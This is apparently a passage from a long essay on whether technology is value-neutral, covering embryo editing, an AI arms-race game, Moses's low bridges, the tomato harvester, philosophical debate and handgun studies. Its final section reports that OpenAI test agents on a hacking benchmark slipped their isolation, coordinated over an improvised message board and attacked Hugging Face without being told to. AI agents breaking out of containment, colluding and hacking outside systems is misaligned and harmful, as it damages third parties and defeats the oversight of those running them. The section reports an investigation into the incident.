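We can calculate how much the second part matters. Suppose a government edited embryos to produce more capable workers and had to wait 25 years for them to grow up. If it could earn 7 per cent a year on other investments, a benefit worth $1 million at the end would be worth 1,000,000 / 1.07^25, or about $184,000, at the start. The same benefit after two years would be worth about $873,000. Few politicians plan 25 years ahead anyway. So it isn't surprising that no country has tried to overtake its rivals by cloning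 or editing its citizens, and we can infer little from that about what countries would do with a technology that brings benefits before the next election.

But a fertility clinic would not have to wait for its money, because parents would pay when the baby arrived, just as owners pay a Texas company about $50,000 for a cloned dog. For clinics, the better explanation is that few people want a cloned child, and people who want a healthy child have alternatives. Couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can usually have several embryos tested and choose one without it, which meets most of the medical demand for embryo editing. Testing doesn't help the rare couples whose embryos would all have the disease. It also doesn't help parents who want traits that neither of them can pass on, and there might be many such parents.

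Demand for something forbidden is also hard to measure. Many people found in vitro fertilisation (IVF) disturbing before the first birth in 1978, but more than ten million IVF babies have been born since. If cloning or editing became safe, the market might be much larger than it looks now. The IVF example counts against the claim that there was nothing to resist, but a determinist can also cite it, because the taboo faded quickly once the technique worked.

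The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, by the research group AI Impacts, looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mainly have affected others. Gene splicing doesn't meet this demanding definition, because the scientists resumed the work and collected the benefits. Mirror bacteria don't meet it either, because a person who believes the warning would expect to suffer along with everyone else, and drug companies can make mirror molecules by chemistry alone. Embryo editing comes closest, since a clinic would receive the money while the child bore the risk.

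In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022), who co-founded AI Impacts, gives a broader list of technologies that she thinks people have slowed drastically for reasons of safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, geoengineering, human genetic modification and much medical research. Her most striking example is a vaccine against group A streptococcus, which kills about 500,000 people a year. The American drug regulator forbade human trials from the 1970s until the 2000s. A vaccine would clearly have been valuable, and the benefit would have come within years. But penicillin treats most of these infections, the deaths are mainly in poor countries whose patients can't pay much, and there is still no licensed vaccine twenty years after the ban ended. The ban probably caused some delay, but scientific difficulty and weak financial incentives seem to have caused a great deal too.

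Grace also points out that technologies can be slow to arrive even when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, though about 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illnesses. If people could fail to act on such a large incentive for eleven years, economic pressure is weaker than the determinist assumes, though it did eventually lead to a drug.

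So the objection shows that human cloning is not evidence that people can refuse something they badly want. The same is mostly true of mirror bacteria. Embryo editing is still partial evidence, because some buyers exist, the method works to some extent, and clinics in many countries have passed up the money. The real test will come if the start-ups can show that it is safe. The objection doesn't weaken the gene splicing example, but that example shows that people can control how a technology is developed, rather than that they can refuse it. Gene splicing was valuable, urgent and profitable, and people still chose when it would resume, what precautions it needed and which experiments had to wait.

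### How AI compares

Commercial demand for AI is much more like the demand for gene splicing than for cloning. Businesses and governments already want what AI does, and companies can sell a new model within weeks of finishing it, without having to wait for a cloned child to grow up. Barnett and colleagues are right that the world's record with cloning is weak evidence about a technology like this. The insulin race is a better guide, and it suggests that people can delay and regulate a profitable technology but are unlikely to abandon it.

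Demand could fall if buyers came to think that a system would harm them too, as the biologists who gave up on mirror cells did. Grace uses a simple game to show how much depends on this. Two rivals each decide whether to build a dangerous AI. Building costs 1 unit. If only one of them builds it, that side takes 10 units from the other, but there is a chance *p* that the AI destroys everything, in which case each side loses 10. Her numbers give the following average results for the player who is choosing:

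| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| I build | 9 − 20*p* | −1 − 10*p* |
| I hold back | 0 | −10 |

If *p* is below 0.45, building is better whatever the rival does, and the two sides are in an ordinary arms race. Above 0.9, holding back is better whatever the rival does. In between, each side does best by copying the other, so both would hold back if each could trust the other to do so. Grace stresses that she made the numbers up, and human extinction would be a far greater loss than ten times a research budget. A larger loss would lower the 0.45 threshold, so two sides that trusted each other would hold back at a much lower risk. The 0.9 threshold would not change, because once a rival is building, the chance of destruction is the same whatever the other side does. The harder problem is getting the players to agree roughly on *p*. The 38 scientists could point to known facts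 about immune systems, while experts on AI disagree enormously about the danger, and the side with the lowest estimate has the strongest reason to build.

Fewer people would have to agree for AI than for embryo editing. Thousands of laboratories and fertility clinics are equipped to handle embryos, but only a few companies can train a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time). Those companies depend on advanced chips that, as Thierry notes, only a handful of firms make and the United States already restricts. In this respect AI is more like gene splicing in 1974, when the leading researchers could fit into one conference centre. But most of those researchers relied on public grants, so the NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding money. AI companies raise their own money, so a government would need to pass a law or control the chips to have similar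 influence over them.

AI training is also easier to detect than embryo editing in some ways. He Jiankui needed only a small team and a few willing couples, and the world learned about the twins only after they were born. Training a frontier model takes a data centre that uses as much electricity as a town, which is hard to hide from a power company or a satellite. But an inspector outside the building can't tell what the chips are computing, and better methods gradually reduce the number of chips needed for a given capability. After training, anyone who obtains a copy of the model can run it on far less equipment. Regulators can enforce a cloning ban clinic by clinic for as long as it lasts, but inspectors looking for a dangerous AI system have their best chance before its developers finish training it.

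## Low bridges and tomato harvesters: can objects carry values?

Japan's muskets, the atomic bomb and gene splicing are mostly evidence about whether people can refuse a technology. The neutrality thesis is a claim about objects, so it needs a different kind of test. Philosophers have argued over the thesis for more than forty years, and their most common example is a set of bridges on Long Island, east of New York City.

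Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) made the bridges famous. Winner argues that people can settle a dispute through the design of an object. He also argues that some technologies, such as nuclear power, require a particular political arrangement no matter who designs them.

An example shows what he means about design. A town that wants to keep lorries out of a street can pass a by-law or put up two stone posts seven feet apart. The by-law stops only drivers who know about it and choose to obey it, and the next council can quickly repeal it. The posts stop every lorry until somebody pays to remove them.

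### The bridges and the buses

From the 1920s, the New York official Robert Moses built parkways, landscaped roads for pleasure driving, across Long Island. Winner counts about two hundred low overpasses there, some with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Buses could not pass under them. According to Winner, Moses wanted them low to keep poor and black New Yorkers, who travelled by bus, away from Jones Beach, the seaside park he had created.

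Winner took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traces it to two people Caro had interviewed. Sidney Shapiro, one of Moses's engineers, said that Moses had told him to build the bridges too low for buses. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, had measured one bridge with a yardstick, found eleven feet of clearance at the kerb and inferred Moses's intent from that. So only Shapiro claimed to know first-hand what Moses had intended, and Joerges could find no earlier source.

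Joerges also thinks the bridges did little to keep people from the beaches. American authorities already barred buses, lorries and other commercial vehicles from parkways almost everywhere. The one exception he found was the road from Washington to Mount Vernon, where bus companies won access after a long fight. Moses could hardly have let buses in even if he had wanted to, and taller bridges would have cost a great deal. People without cars could reach Long Island's beaches by other routes. Moses did veto a railway branch line to Jones Beach, and few black New Yorkers went there, but Joerges believes they had many reasons to go elsewhere, including the fare. In 1951 Moses himself told the mayor that an 80-cent fare was driving poorer families to the overcrowded beach at Coney Island.

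The dispute has continued. After the American transport secretary, Pete Buttigieg, alluded to the bridges in 2021, the historian Peter Shulman told the Washington Post that scholars had largely debunked the story, according to Outside the Beltway's *Robert Moses Bridge Story Debunked*. But the newspaper also consulted Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning who had compared the clearances of 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with those of 20 on other parkways of the period. Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* reports that those on Moses's parkway were substantially lower.

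A general ban on buses can't explain that difference if the other parkways had the same ban. Joerges says that Moses took great care to fit each bridge to its natural surroundings, which might explain part of the difference. Moses may have built low to keep buses out permanently, or because he liked the look of low bridges, or for both reasons. The measurements can't show his views on race.

Joerges goes further than his evidence when he claims that an object's power is hardly ever in its physical form, and comes instead from its "authorization", the rules about who may use it. In April 2018 a coach full of students drove onto a Long Island parkway despite a legal ban on coaches, and stopped only when it hit a low overpass, injuring dozens of people. *Path Dependence* (Ein Habar, 2023) cites the crash when describing how the bridges physically enforce the ban.

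That effect would be the same even if Shapiro had invented the whole story. In *The Public Thing*, Mark Coeckelbergh accepts Joerges's correction but still holds that artefacts can have political consequences, whether or not anybody intends them. Joerges concedes that Winner has many other plausible examples that don't depend on a designer's secret purpose.

### A machine that suits large farms

The best of these is the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. The machine handled tomatoes roughly, so plant breeders produced tougher varieties, which Winner says were less tasty. The harvester cut harvesting costs by about five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, although the total crop grew.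 Winner cites an estimate that mechanisation had eliminated 32,000 jobs in the industry by the late 1970s.

Rough arithmetic suggests why small farms dropped out. Suppose the machine saves six dollars a ton, not counting its price, and an acre yields 20 tons. A grower then has to harvest about 8,300 tons, or 417 acres, to recover the machine's $50,000 price. A farm with 400 acres of tomatoes could do this in little more than a year, but one with 40 acres would need more than ten years, and the machine might not last that long.

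The researchers wanted an efficient machine, and growers used it as intended. Winner does not accuse anyone of a plot, but he writes that the "technological deck" had been stacked in advance in favour of certain interests. Anyone who looked only for misuse would have found none and missed the machine's largest effects.

The machine was not the only cause. Growers had relied on Mexican labourers who came under an official scheme, the Bracero programme, and most growers switched to machines only after the American government ended the scheme in 1964. Some small growers would probably have gone out of business anyway. In 1979 lawyers for farm workers and small farmers sued the university for spending public money on research that mainly helped large growers. They partly won in 1987, but an appeal court reversed the decision two years later. By then the harvester was in general use, and the case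 was about how a public university should choose its research.

### What nuclear power requires

Winner's claim about nuclear power is harder to assess because he makes such claims in stronger and weaker forms. A technology might require a political arrangement or only fit well with it. The arrangement might cover only how the plant is run or extend to the society around it.

Joerges summarises the boldest version as the claim that we can't have nuclear plants and keep democracy. There is strong evidence against this. France has generated most of its electricity from reactors since the 1980s, Sweden and Finland have also used them for decades, and all three have remained democracies. But a reactor needs guards, trained operators, a strict chain of command and some secrecy about how the guards work. A household can put solar panels on its roof without any of these, though a large company can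 also own a solar farm.

Someone who thinks technology is neutral can accept that reactors need guards without thinking that reactors are good or bad. But a government that chooses nuclear power also chooses the guards and the secrecy, years before anyone uses the electricity.

### Looking for the value in the concrete

The philosopher Joseph Pitt could accept most of this, because his defence of neutrality concerns where values are located. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), who rejects the defence, reconstructs it in three steps:

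1. If an artefact embodies a value in more than a trivial sense, people must be able to identify that value empirically from the artefact.
2. People cannot identify values empirically from artefacts.
3. Therefore artefacts either embody no values or embody them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt does not argue for the first premise directly, but it suits his outlook. He is a pragmatist, and pragmatists think a distinction is meaningless if it makes no practical difference to anyone. A value that nobody could detect would seem to make no such difference. He also defines a value as someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates people to act. A concrete bridge does not endorse anything, so it cannot hold a value in this sense.

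Pitt defends the second premise, that technology is neutral, by asking where the value is in the plans for one of Moses's overpasses. The plans show the overpass's height as a number next to a double-headed arrow. If that number is Moses's value, Pitt asks, why isn't the depth of the roadbed one too? In the finished bridge he sees bricks and stones but no values, and he asks how much the values weigh.

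He adds that people disagree about what an object stands for. The president of Virginia Tech may see its football stadium as a symbol of prestige, while the players see it as a step towards a professional career. An object can also work against the value its designer had in mind. If bus manufacturers had responded to the low bridges by selling lower and cheaper buses, black New Yorkers could have reached the beach by public transport.

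The conclusion allows for values in a trivial sense. Suppose engineers can cast a concrete ceiling by a cheaper method. How sure they need to be that the method is safe depends on how they weigh safety against cost, and the finished ceiling reflects that judgment. But Pitt thinks all human decisions involve values, so this is not special to technology. He also suspects that people who find values in machines want something to blame for their own choices.

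Wayne Iba of Westmont College reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. *All Technology is Value-neutral, but Not Always Beneficial* (Iba, 2014) describes the world as a set of possible situations, linked by the actions that lead from one to another. People choose the actions they believe will lead to the situations they prefer. A technology adds or removes a link. For example, if the only route from A to B runs through C, a tunnel adds a direct route, and people who want to reach B may start using it. Iba holds that the new link has no value in itself, and that using it reveals only people's own values.

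In this model, a low bridge removes the link that a bus passenger would have taken along the parkway and leaves the motorist's link in place. The harvester adds a link that is worth using only if you have a large farm. So we can accept everything Iba says about values and still care very much about which links engineers add or remove.

Iba defends the neutrality thesis but does not conclude that we should focus only on how technology is used. He says that technology can undermine human values as well as advance them, and he wants critics to examine the people who make technologies as well as those who use them. He also says he might have to revise his view if advanced AI systems came to hold values of their own, which seems less remote now that companies train dispositions into their models.

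### Benches, dikes and an old computer

Miller attacks both of Pitt's premises. He answers the first by arguing that a value can be present even if people can't detect it. A blind woman might admire great archers but be unable to recognise one. Some designs work better because people overlook their purpose. For example, a city may put high bars between the seats of its benches to stop homeless people from sleeping on them, and most passers-by don't notice what the bars are for.

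Miller argues against the second premise with a test for whether an artefact embodies a value. It does if its function reflects that value, it needs certain physical features to perform the function effectively, and those features have no other reasonable justification. Miller assumes for the sake of argument that Winner's story about the bridges is true. Otherwise the bridges fail the test, because the cost of raising them and the look of the landscape are both reasonable justifications for building them low. Even the bench may not pass, since a bar can help an older person to stand up.

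Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes, whose account Miller discusses, give a clearer example by comparing a knife with a sea dike. We can say that a knife cuts without mentioning the good or bad ends it might serve. But a dike's function is to protect people from flooding, which is hard to separate from the value of keeping them safe. Because engineers design the dike for the sake of safety, van de Poel and Kroes conclude that the dike itself embodies safety.

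They call this an *extrinsic final* value. It is "final" because the dike is more than a means to some value found elsewhere, and "extrinsic" because the value depends on how people judge things. Miller explains "extrinsic" with a gun floating in outer space, which has no value, good or bad, because nobody is there to use it or be shot. Van de Poel and Kroes also require an embodied value to come from the object's physical properties. This excludes a rare stamp, which may be valuable but whose rarity doesn't come from its physical properties.

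Pitt could answer that safety matters to the people behind the dike and not to the dike. The same dike might push floodwater onto the opposite bank, where the neighbours would judge it differently. If the value depends on who is judging, then saying that a dike embodies safety seems to mean that engineers shaped it to protect certain people and that it does so, both of which Pitt can accept.

Miller is more persuasive when he argues that values in technology are not trivial, because objects last. A legislature can repeal a discriminatory law in a day, but replacing two hundred bridges takes years. The builders of the New York subway could have made it accessible to people in wheelchairs, but changing it now means digging much of it up. In 2022 its operator agreed to make nearly all the stations accessible by 2055. In 2015, a Commodore Amiga from the 1980s still controlled the air conditioning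 in 19 schools in Grand Rapids, Michigan. A replacement would have cost $1.5 million to $2 million, so the schools occasionally called back the person who had programmed it as a high-school student.

Miller sometimes makes objects sound more permanent than they are. He cites a failed attempt to replace a polluting motorway through Maastricht with a tunnel, but the city opened one in 2016. A fairer claim is that a design often constrains people for decades after anyone last thought about it, including people who never agreed to it. This gives designers a reason to take more care than someone whose decision is easy to reverse. Pitt's comparison with other human decisions leaves that out.

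### A broken hammer

Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, agrees with Miller that technology can carry values but thinks most of Miller's arguments fail. Heyndels argues that a blind enthusiast might recognise a good archer from the way she talks about archery or the time she takes to shoot. More importantly, Pitt's first premise requires only that somebody could identify the value, perhaps with special training. If a social media company's algorithm boosted the owner's posts, most people could not tell from the code, but a programmer might. Miller's hidden purposes are also hard to identify, but people could still identify them.

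Miller also argues that a danger sign embodies safety partly through its shape and reflective surface, which help drivers see it. Heyndels replies that Pitt can agree that a warning needs suitable materials and still deny that the materials themselves embody safety.

In Heyndels's view, Pitt's real mistake is to treat an artefact as just a physical object. Suppose a physicist records the mass, shape and position of every part of a broken hammer. The record won't include the fact that the hammer is broken, because a lump of matter can't be broken unless it is supposed to do something. To describe it as a hammer, we have to mention its function, and usually what its makers intended.

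Researchers can investigate functions. Biologists worked out what hearts are for, and Caro and Joerges disagree about evidence of what Moses wanted. Historians have established that the Nazis built gas chambers to murder people and used them for that purpose. Heyndels argues that this is enough to identify a moral value from the artefact, and that Pitt's second premise is therefore false. Pitt claims that artefacts *cannot* embody values, so a single possible exception would refute him. The bridges could therefore be a counterexample even if Winner was wrong about Moses, as long as somebody could have built them for the reason Winner gave.

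Heyndels also counts what later users intend. This answers Michael Klenk's objection to van de Poel and Kroes, who considered only the designer's intentions and so could not explain how an artefact's value might change. Heyndels quotes the mathematician Hannah Fry, who believes technology is neutral, as saying that GPS was invented to launch nuclear missiles and now helps to deliver pizzas. On Heyndels's account, a system like GPS can come to embody a different value once most people use it for something else.

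Some functions are unintended. A 2009 video showed a Hewlett-Packard camera that followed a white woman's face as she moved but not a black man's. The company need not have intended this. Heyndels would still say that such a camera goes against fairness if it contributes to a wider pattern of inequality, and that designers can be at fault for failing to check.

His account has an odd consequence, though. Suppose two builders put up identical low bridges, one to exclude bus passengers and the other to save concrete. The bridges stop the same buses and may contribute equally to inequality, but only the first has a discriminatory purpose, and that is entirely because of what its builder was thinking. Pitt could say that this was his point. Heyndels comes close to agreeing, since he holds that the values in artefacts derive from what people intend or culpably overlook, and that only people are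 responsible for them.

So they disagree mainly about whether a full description of a bridge includes its purpose. Heyndels seems right that it does, if only because engineers could hardly design or repair anything without knowing what it was for.

### Does anything practical depend on it?

None of this shows that objects deserve blame, and neither Miller nor Heyndels wants to blame a bridge instead of its builder. But the harvester refutes the much stronger claim that a technology makes no difference apart from what its users intend. How much difference a tool makes simply by being available is an empirical question, and researchers have gathered a good deal of evidence about guns. The dike and the gas chamber also show that not all artefacts serve good and bad ends equally well.

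Miller thinks belief in neutrality does harm because it stops engineers from asking moral questions about their work. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, admitted in his memoirs that he had exploited "the technician's often blind devotion to his task". He wrote that because technology seemed morally neutral, the technicians had no scruples about their work. Miller also draws on the philosopher Eric Katz, who studied the furnaces in the death camps. The furnaces' designers had added chambers to burn bodies faster, and had made no provision for keeping each person's ashes separate.

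Speer's technicians are evidence that people can use neutrality as an excuse, though blaming the machine is no better. If the technicians held Pitt's version of neutrality, they misunderstood it, because Pitt places values in people, including the people who draw the plans.

Miller also argues that if death camps were neutral, they would need to have good uses as well as bad ones, and engineers would have to weigh them before refusing to build. But Pitt says only that an object has no value in itself, which does not imply that its likely uses are balanced. An engineer who expects people to use a building for mass murder has an overwhelming reason not to build it, whether or not the building itself embodies values.

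Much the same is true of less terrible designs. We can say that the harvester embodied a preference for large farms, or that its designers thought too little about small ones. Either way, the university had its best chance to find out whether a smaller, cheaper machine was possible while its engineers were still drawing up plans and thousands of growers might still have bought one.

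## Handguns and the claim that people, not guns, kill

"Guns don't kill people, people kill people" is probably the best-known version of the neutrality thesis. As a claim about blame it is right, since a gun does nothing until somebody picks it up. But people who use the slogan against gun laws usually mean something about causes as well. They mean that a person who intends to kill will find a way, so it matters little who has a gun or what kind it is. If so, then once we fix a person's intention,

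P(death | intention, gun at hand) = P(death | intention, no gun at hand)

This is a factual claim, and researchers can test it.

The slogan is also right that most gun owners harm nobody. According to *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023), a release from the American research organisation RAND, Americans own between 265 million and 393 million guns, and more than 45,000 Americans die from gun injuries each year. Even if every death involved a different gun, at most about one gun in 5,900 would be involved in a death each year. A gun can also protect its owner, though RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies* (2020) describes the evidence on defensive gun use as far less robust than the evidence on injuries and deaths.

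Just over half of those 45,000 deaths are suicides, although the slogan makes most people think of a determined murderer. People often attempt suicide on impulse, during a crisis that passes. Most survive, and most survivors do not later die by suicide. Because the intention can be short-lived, what is within reach at the time may matter a great deal.

### Twenty-six million Californians

The largest test of this is *Handgun Ownership and Suicide in California* (Studdert et al., 2020). California requires almost every lawful gun transfer to go through a licensed dealer, who reports it to the state. Studdert and colleagues linked these reports to voter rolls and death records. They followed, for up to 12 years, 26.3 million adults who had no earlier record of acquiring a handgun, and 676,425 of them acquired one.

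They then compared owners with non-owners from the same neighbourhood, adjusting for age, sex, race and ownership of rifles or shotguns. Counting suicides by every method, men who owned handguns died by suicide at 3.34 times the rate of other men, and women who owned them at 7.16 times the rate of other women. If owners had only used guns in place of other methods, their overall suicide rates would have been about the same as those of non-owners. Male owners did have a lower rate of suicide by other methods, but the difference was far too small to offset their higher rate of gun suicide, and among women there was no such difference.

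Even so, only 1,354 owners, or about one in 500, died by suicide while they owned a handgun. For men and women together the ratio was 3.67. If the whole association is causal, ownership accounts for (3.67 − 1)/3.67, or 73 per cent, of these deaths. That would be about 985 extra deaths among new owners in one state, even though nearly every owner can be right that their own handgun did them no harm.

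### Are owners different to begin with?

People choose whether to buy a handgun, so owners may have been at higher risk before they bought one. They did differ from non-owners in other ways. Their overall death rate was 20 per cent lower, which Studdert and colleagues attribute to buyers being healthier and richer rather than to protection from the gun.

Some people may buy a gun because they already intend to end their lives. Studdert and colleagues accept that this probably explains part of the very high suicide rate in the first weeks after purchase. But 52 per cent of the owners' gun suicides happened more than a year after they first acquired a handgun, when an earlier intention is a less plausible explanation. Owners' rate of gun suicide fell to 1.58 times that of non-owners in the fourth to sixth years, but was 2.61 times as high after that.

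The study had no data on mental illness, but national surveys have found similar rates of depression, suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts among people with and without guns. Studdert and colleagues looked at three causes of death that are more common among people who smoke, drink heavily or inject drugs, because these habits also predict suicide. Owners had lower death rates from lung cancer and alcoholic liver disease. Their death rate from endocarditis, a heart infection linked to injecting drugs, was 60 per cent higher, but this could easily be chance. The check is useful but imperfect, because owners were generally healthier, which could hide some extra drinking or smoking.

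Finally, they calculated how strong a hidden difference would have to be to explain the whole result. For a ratio *R*, the answer (called the E-value) is

*E* = *R* + √(*R*(*R* − 1))

With *R* = 3.67, *E* is 6.8. To explain the whole association, a hidden trait would have to multiply the risk of suicide by about 6.8 and be about 6.8 times as common among owners. Major depression might raise the risk that much, but it would have to be far more common among owners than the surveys suggest. A weaker trait could still explain part of the association. For the gun suicide ratio of 1.58 in years four to six, *E* is only 2.5, so the long-term effect is less certain than the overall one.

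### What happened in Australia

A change in the law is a different kind of test, because it affects people who did not choose it. In 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania, and Australia's governments responded with the National Firearms Agreement. They banned several types of gun, tightened licensing and bought back about 650,000 weapons.

In the 18 years before the reforms, Australia had 13 shootings in which at least five victims died. A study of the first 20 years afterwards found none, according to Macquarie University. At the old rate, we would expect about 14. The rate might have fallen anyway, because mass shootings can come in clusters and governments acted just after the worst one, but it probably would not have fallen to zero for two decades.

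The effect on other deaths is much less clear. Total gun deaths were already falling by 3 per cent a year before 1996, and then fell by 5 per cent a year. After ten years, the faster decline would leave about 19 per cent fewer deaths a year than the slower one. But it is hard to know whether the decline would have sped up without the reforms.

Baker and McPhedran (2007), in *Gun Laws and Sudden Death*, found a significant change only in gun suicides. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* describes a study whose researchers compared Australia with a weighted mixture of 28 other countries and found that homicide fell after the buyback but suicide did not change significantly. Lee and Suardi (2008), in *Australian Firearms Buyback and Its Effect on Gun Deaths*, looked for sudden breaks in the trends and found little evidence of an effect on either, though such tests can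 miss a gradual change. Lee and Suardi also found no sign that people switched to other methods.

The most sceptical result comes from Gilmour and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of the Australian National Firearms Agreement on Suicide and Homicide Mortality*. They compared gun deaths with other deaths and found no benefit for suicide, because suicides without guns were falling too. But they did not conclude that gun laws make no difference. According to the Los Angeles Times (2018), they thought broader changes to Australia's gun laws in 1991 had probably done more than the 1996 agreement.

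*The Effects of the 1996 National Firearms Agreement in Australia* (Ramchand and Saunders, 2021) reviews these studies for RAND. It concludes that the strongest evidence is consistent with fewer mass shootings, gun suicides and killings of women, but that other factors might explain the fall in suicides. Evidence from Canada is less favourable to gun laws. *Effect of firearms legislation on suicide and homicide in Canada* (Langmann, 2020) found no reduction in the total male suicide rate associated with three rounds of screening, licensing and training requirements. This is what we would expect if the slogan were true, and it is a good reason not to assume that every restriction on access saves lives.

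### How a thing without values can change what people do

None of these studies needs to find a value in a handgun. The philosopher David Morrow explains why in *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things* (2013). He treats an invention as something that lowers the cost of reaching a goal, and he counts time, effort and emotional strain as costs. If *u* is how much a person values an option and *c* is what it costs them, they choose A over B when

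*u*_A − *c*_A > *u*_B − *c*_B

An invention changes *c* but not *u*. Morrow imagines Iris, who loves musicals and lives three hours from New York. Seeing a Broadway show takes her nine hours, including the journey, while a local production takes three, so she doesn't go to Broadway. A new train then cuts the journey to an hour each way, and she starts going. Her tastes haven't changed, and explaining her new behaviour doesn't require assuming that the train has tastes of its own.

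Morrow uses this model against one version of the neutrality thesis, which holds that an invention can do harm on balance only if its users act in ignorance or have "vicious" preferences, meaning preferences that we could condemn a person simply for having. His main counterexample is fishing. Crews with industrial equipment can exhaust a large fishery, which crews with traditional boats can hardly do. Each crew then gains by catching more, whatever the others do, until there are too few fish left for anyone. None of the crews wanted this outcome, and their desire to earn a living isn't vicious.

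A defender of neutrality can answer that the outcome still depends on the users, because less selfish crews would have left enough fish. The philosopher John Danaher makes a similar objection in a piece for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He thinks that someone who knows what overfishing does, and overfishes anyway, deserves some blame. Morrow replies that people cannot be morally required to make constant sacrifices, especially when one crew's restraint would save hardly any fish. He adds that nearly everyone is a little selfish and impatient. Blaming these failings for the result is like saying that the problem with a toxic insecticide is that people are susceptible to it.

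Danaher seems right about the informed fisherman. But if the defender is entirely right about blame, the number of fish left still depends on the equipment as well as the crews' preferences, and a government can limit the size of nets more easily than it can make people less selfish. Similarly, we can hold a murderer fully responsible and still expect fewer murders if fewer people in his position have guns. Even if handguns are morally neutral, as Joseph Pitt would hold, their supply and design can affect how many people die.

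Morrow is cautious about policy because he thinks an invention's effects are often very hard to predict, and that inventors might stop inventing if society punished them for harm they couldn't foresee. He is more hopeful about predicting which of several designs will do best. Danaher points out that technology can also make good behaviour easier, for example by helping to check whether crews are keeping to their quotas.

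### Rules on use, access and design

In Morrow's terms, criminal law raises the expected cost of shooting someone. Rules on access make guns harder to get, and rules on design affect what a person can do with one. The threat of prison does little to deter someone who does not expect to survive, and a court can punish a killing only after it has happened. Rules on access and design can work even if nobody has noticed that a person intends to shoot someone.

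The fifth and last scheduled edition of RAND's review of American gun laws (RAND, 2026) covers 207 studies and 18 types of policy. The review's highest grade for evidence is "supportive", followed by "moderate" and "limited". The table gives findings from several editions.

| Law | What it regulates | What RAND found |
|---|---|---|
| Child-access prevention | How owners store guns | Supportive evidence of fewer gun injuries and deaths among young people |
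| Minimum age to buy | Access | Supportive evidence of fewer gun suicides among young people (2024) |
| Waiting periods | Access | Moderate evidence of less gun violence (2020) |
| Permit to purchase | Access | Greater confidence that they may reduce homicides (2026) |
| Bans on high-capacity magazines | Design | Limited evidence of fewer mass shootings (2023) |
| Stand-your-ground | Use | Supportive evidence of *more* gun homicides (2020) |

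Stand-your-ground laws let people use deadly force in self-defence without first trying to retreat. The evidence that these laws increase gun homicides is a good argument for paying attention to use, since changing the rules for users seems to have led to more deaths. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funds the project, reported that in the 2023 edition only findings about how people store, carry and use guns received the highest grade. Evidence about buying guns was weaker until the next edition, when minimum-age laws reached the top grade, according to The Trace (2024).

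The categories overlap, though. A child-access law governs how adults store guns, but its purpose is to keep guns away from children. It would be pointless if only the child's intentions mattered. Napoletano (2026), in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals*, reports that these laws still have RAND's highest rating.

There is little evidence on design. Rosanna Smart, who led the review, told Governing in 2023 that magazine bans were the only policy with even limited evidence of reducing mass public shootings. RAND has found too little good research to reach a conclusion about many other combinations of law and outcome, including most effects on self-defence and hunting, but it warns that a lack of evidence does not mean the laws fail.

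Lee Williams, in *Billionaire-funded 5th edition of RAND's gun policy report*, written for a gun-rights group, objects that Arnold Ventures wanted these results and paid for them. The funding is a reason to check RAND's grades against the original studies, but Williams would need to find mistakes in the grades to show that they are wrong.

Australia is now trying access and design rules again. In December 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney. The Straits Times' *Australia's capital to join gun buyback in response to Bondi Beach attack* (2026) describes their guns as legally obtained. Australia had a record 4.1 million guns by then, more than before Port Arthur, though its population had also grown by about half. The Business Times' *Australia to buy back guns, toughen laws after Bondi massacre* (2026) reports that in January 2026 parliament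 passed a law for another buyback and stricter licence checks, and restricted licences to citizens.

New South Wales, where the attack happened, has paid attention to both guns and their users. According to Outlook India's *Australian PM Albanese Announces November Start For Major Gun Buyback Scheme* (2026), the state now allows each person no more than four guns and has moved several designs, including the type of rifle the attackers used, into a highly restricted class. It plans to start buying guns back on 2 November. The limit of four would not stop an attacker who needed only one or two, so the restrictions on who can get which gun may matter more. Farmers are among those who object, and nearly all the people who give up a gun would never have shot anyone. But the government cannot tell in advance who the exceptions will be, so it must decide whether the lives it expects to save are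 worth the burden on everyone else.

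## AI agents that did harm no user asked for

Nobody directs each step an AI agent takes, so it can do harm that nobody decided on. The slogan about guns applies only when somebody decides to shoot. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI took nine days to connect the main break-in to its own agents.

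### What OpenAI asked the agents to do

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack software. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the instructions made clear that no other method would count. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which tests what AI systems can do, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI studying records of the agents' actions and the reasoning they wrote out before acting.

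OpenAI did ask for hacking, but only of practice targets inside a closed environment. Many of the agents could not succeed. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs are impossible to attack through the intended weakness. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models.

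OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. One agent with an impossible task found a way to leave messages where others could see them. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

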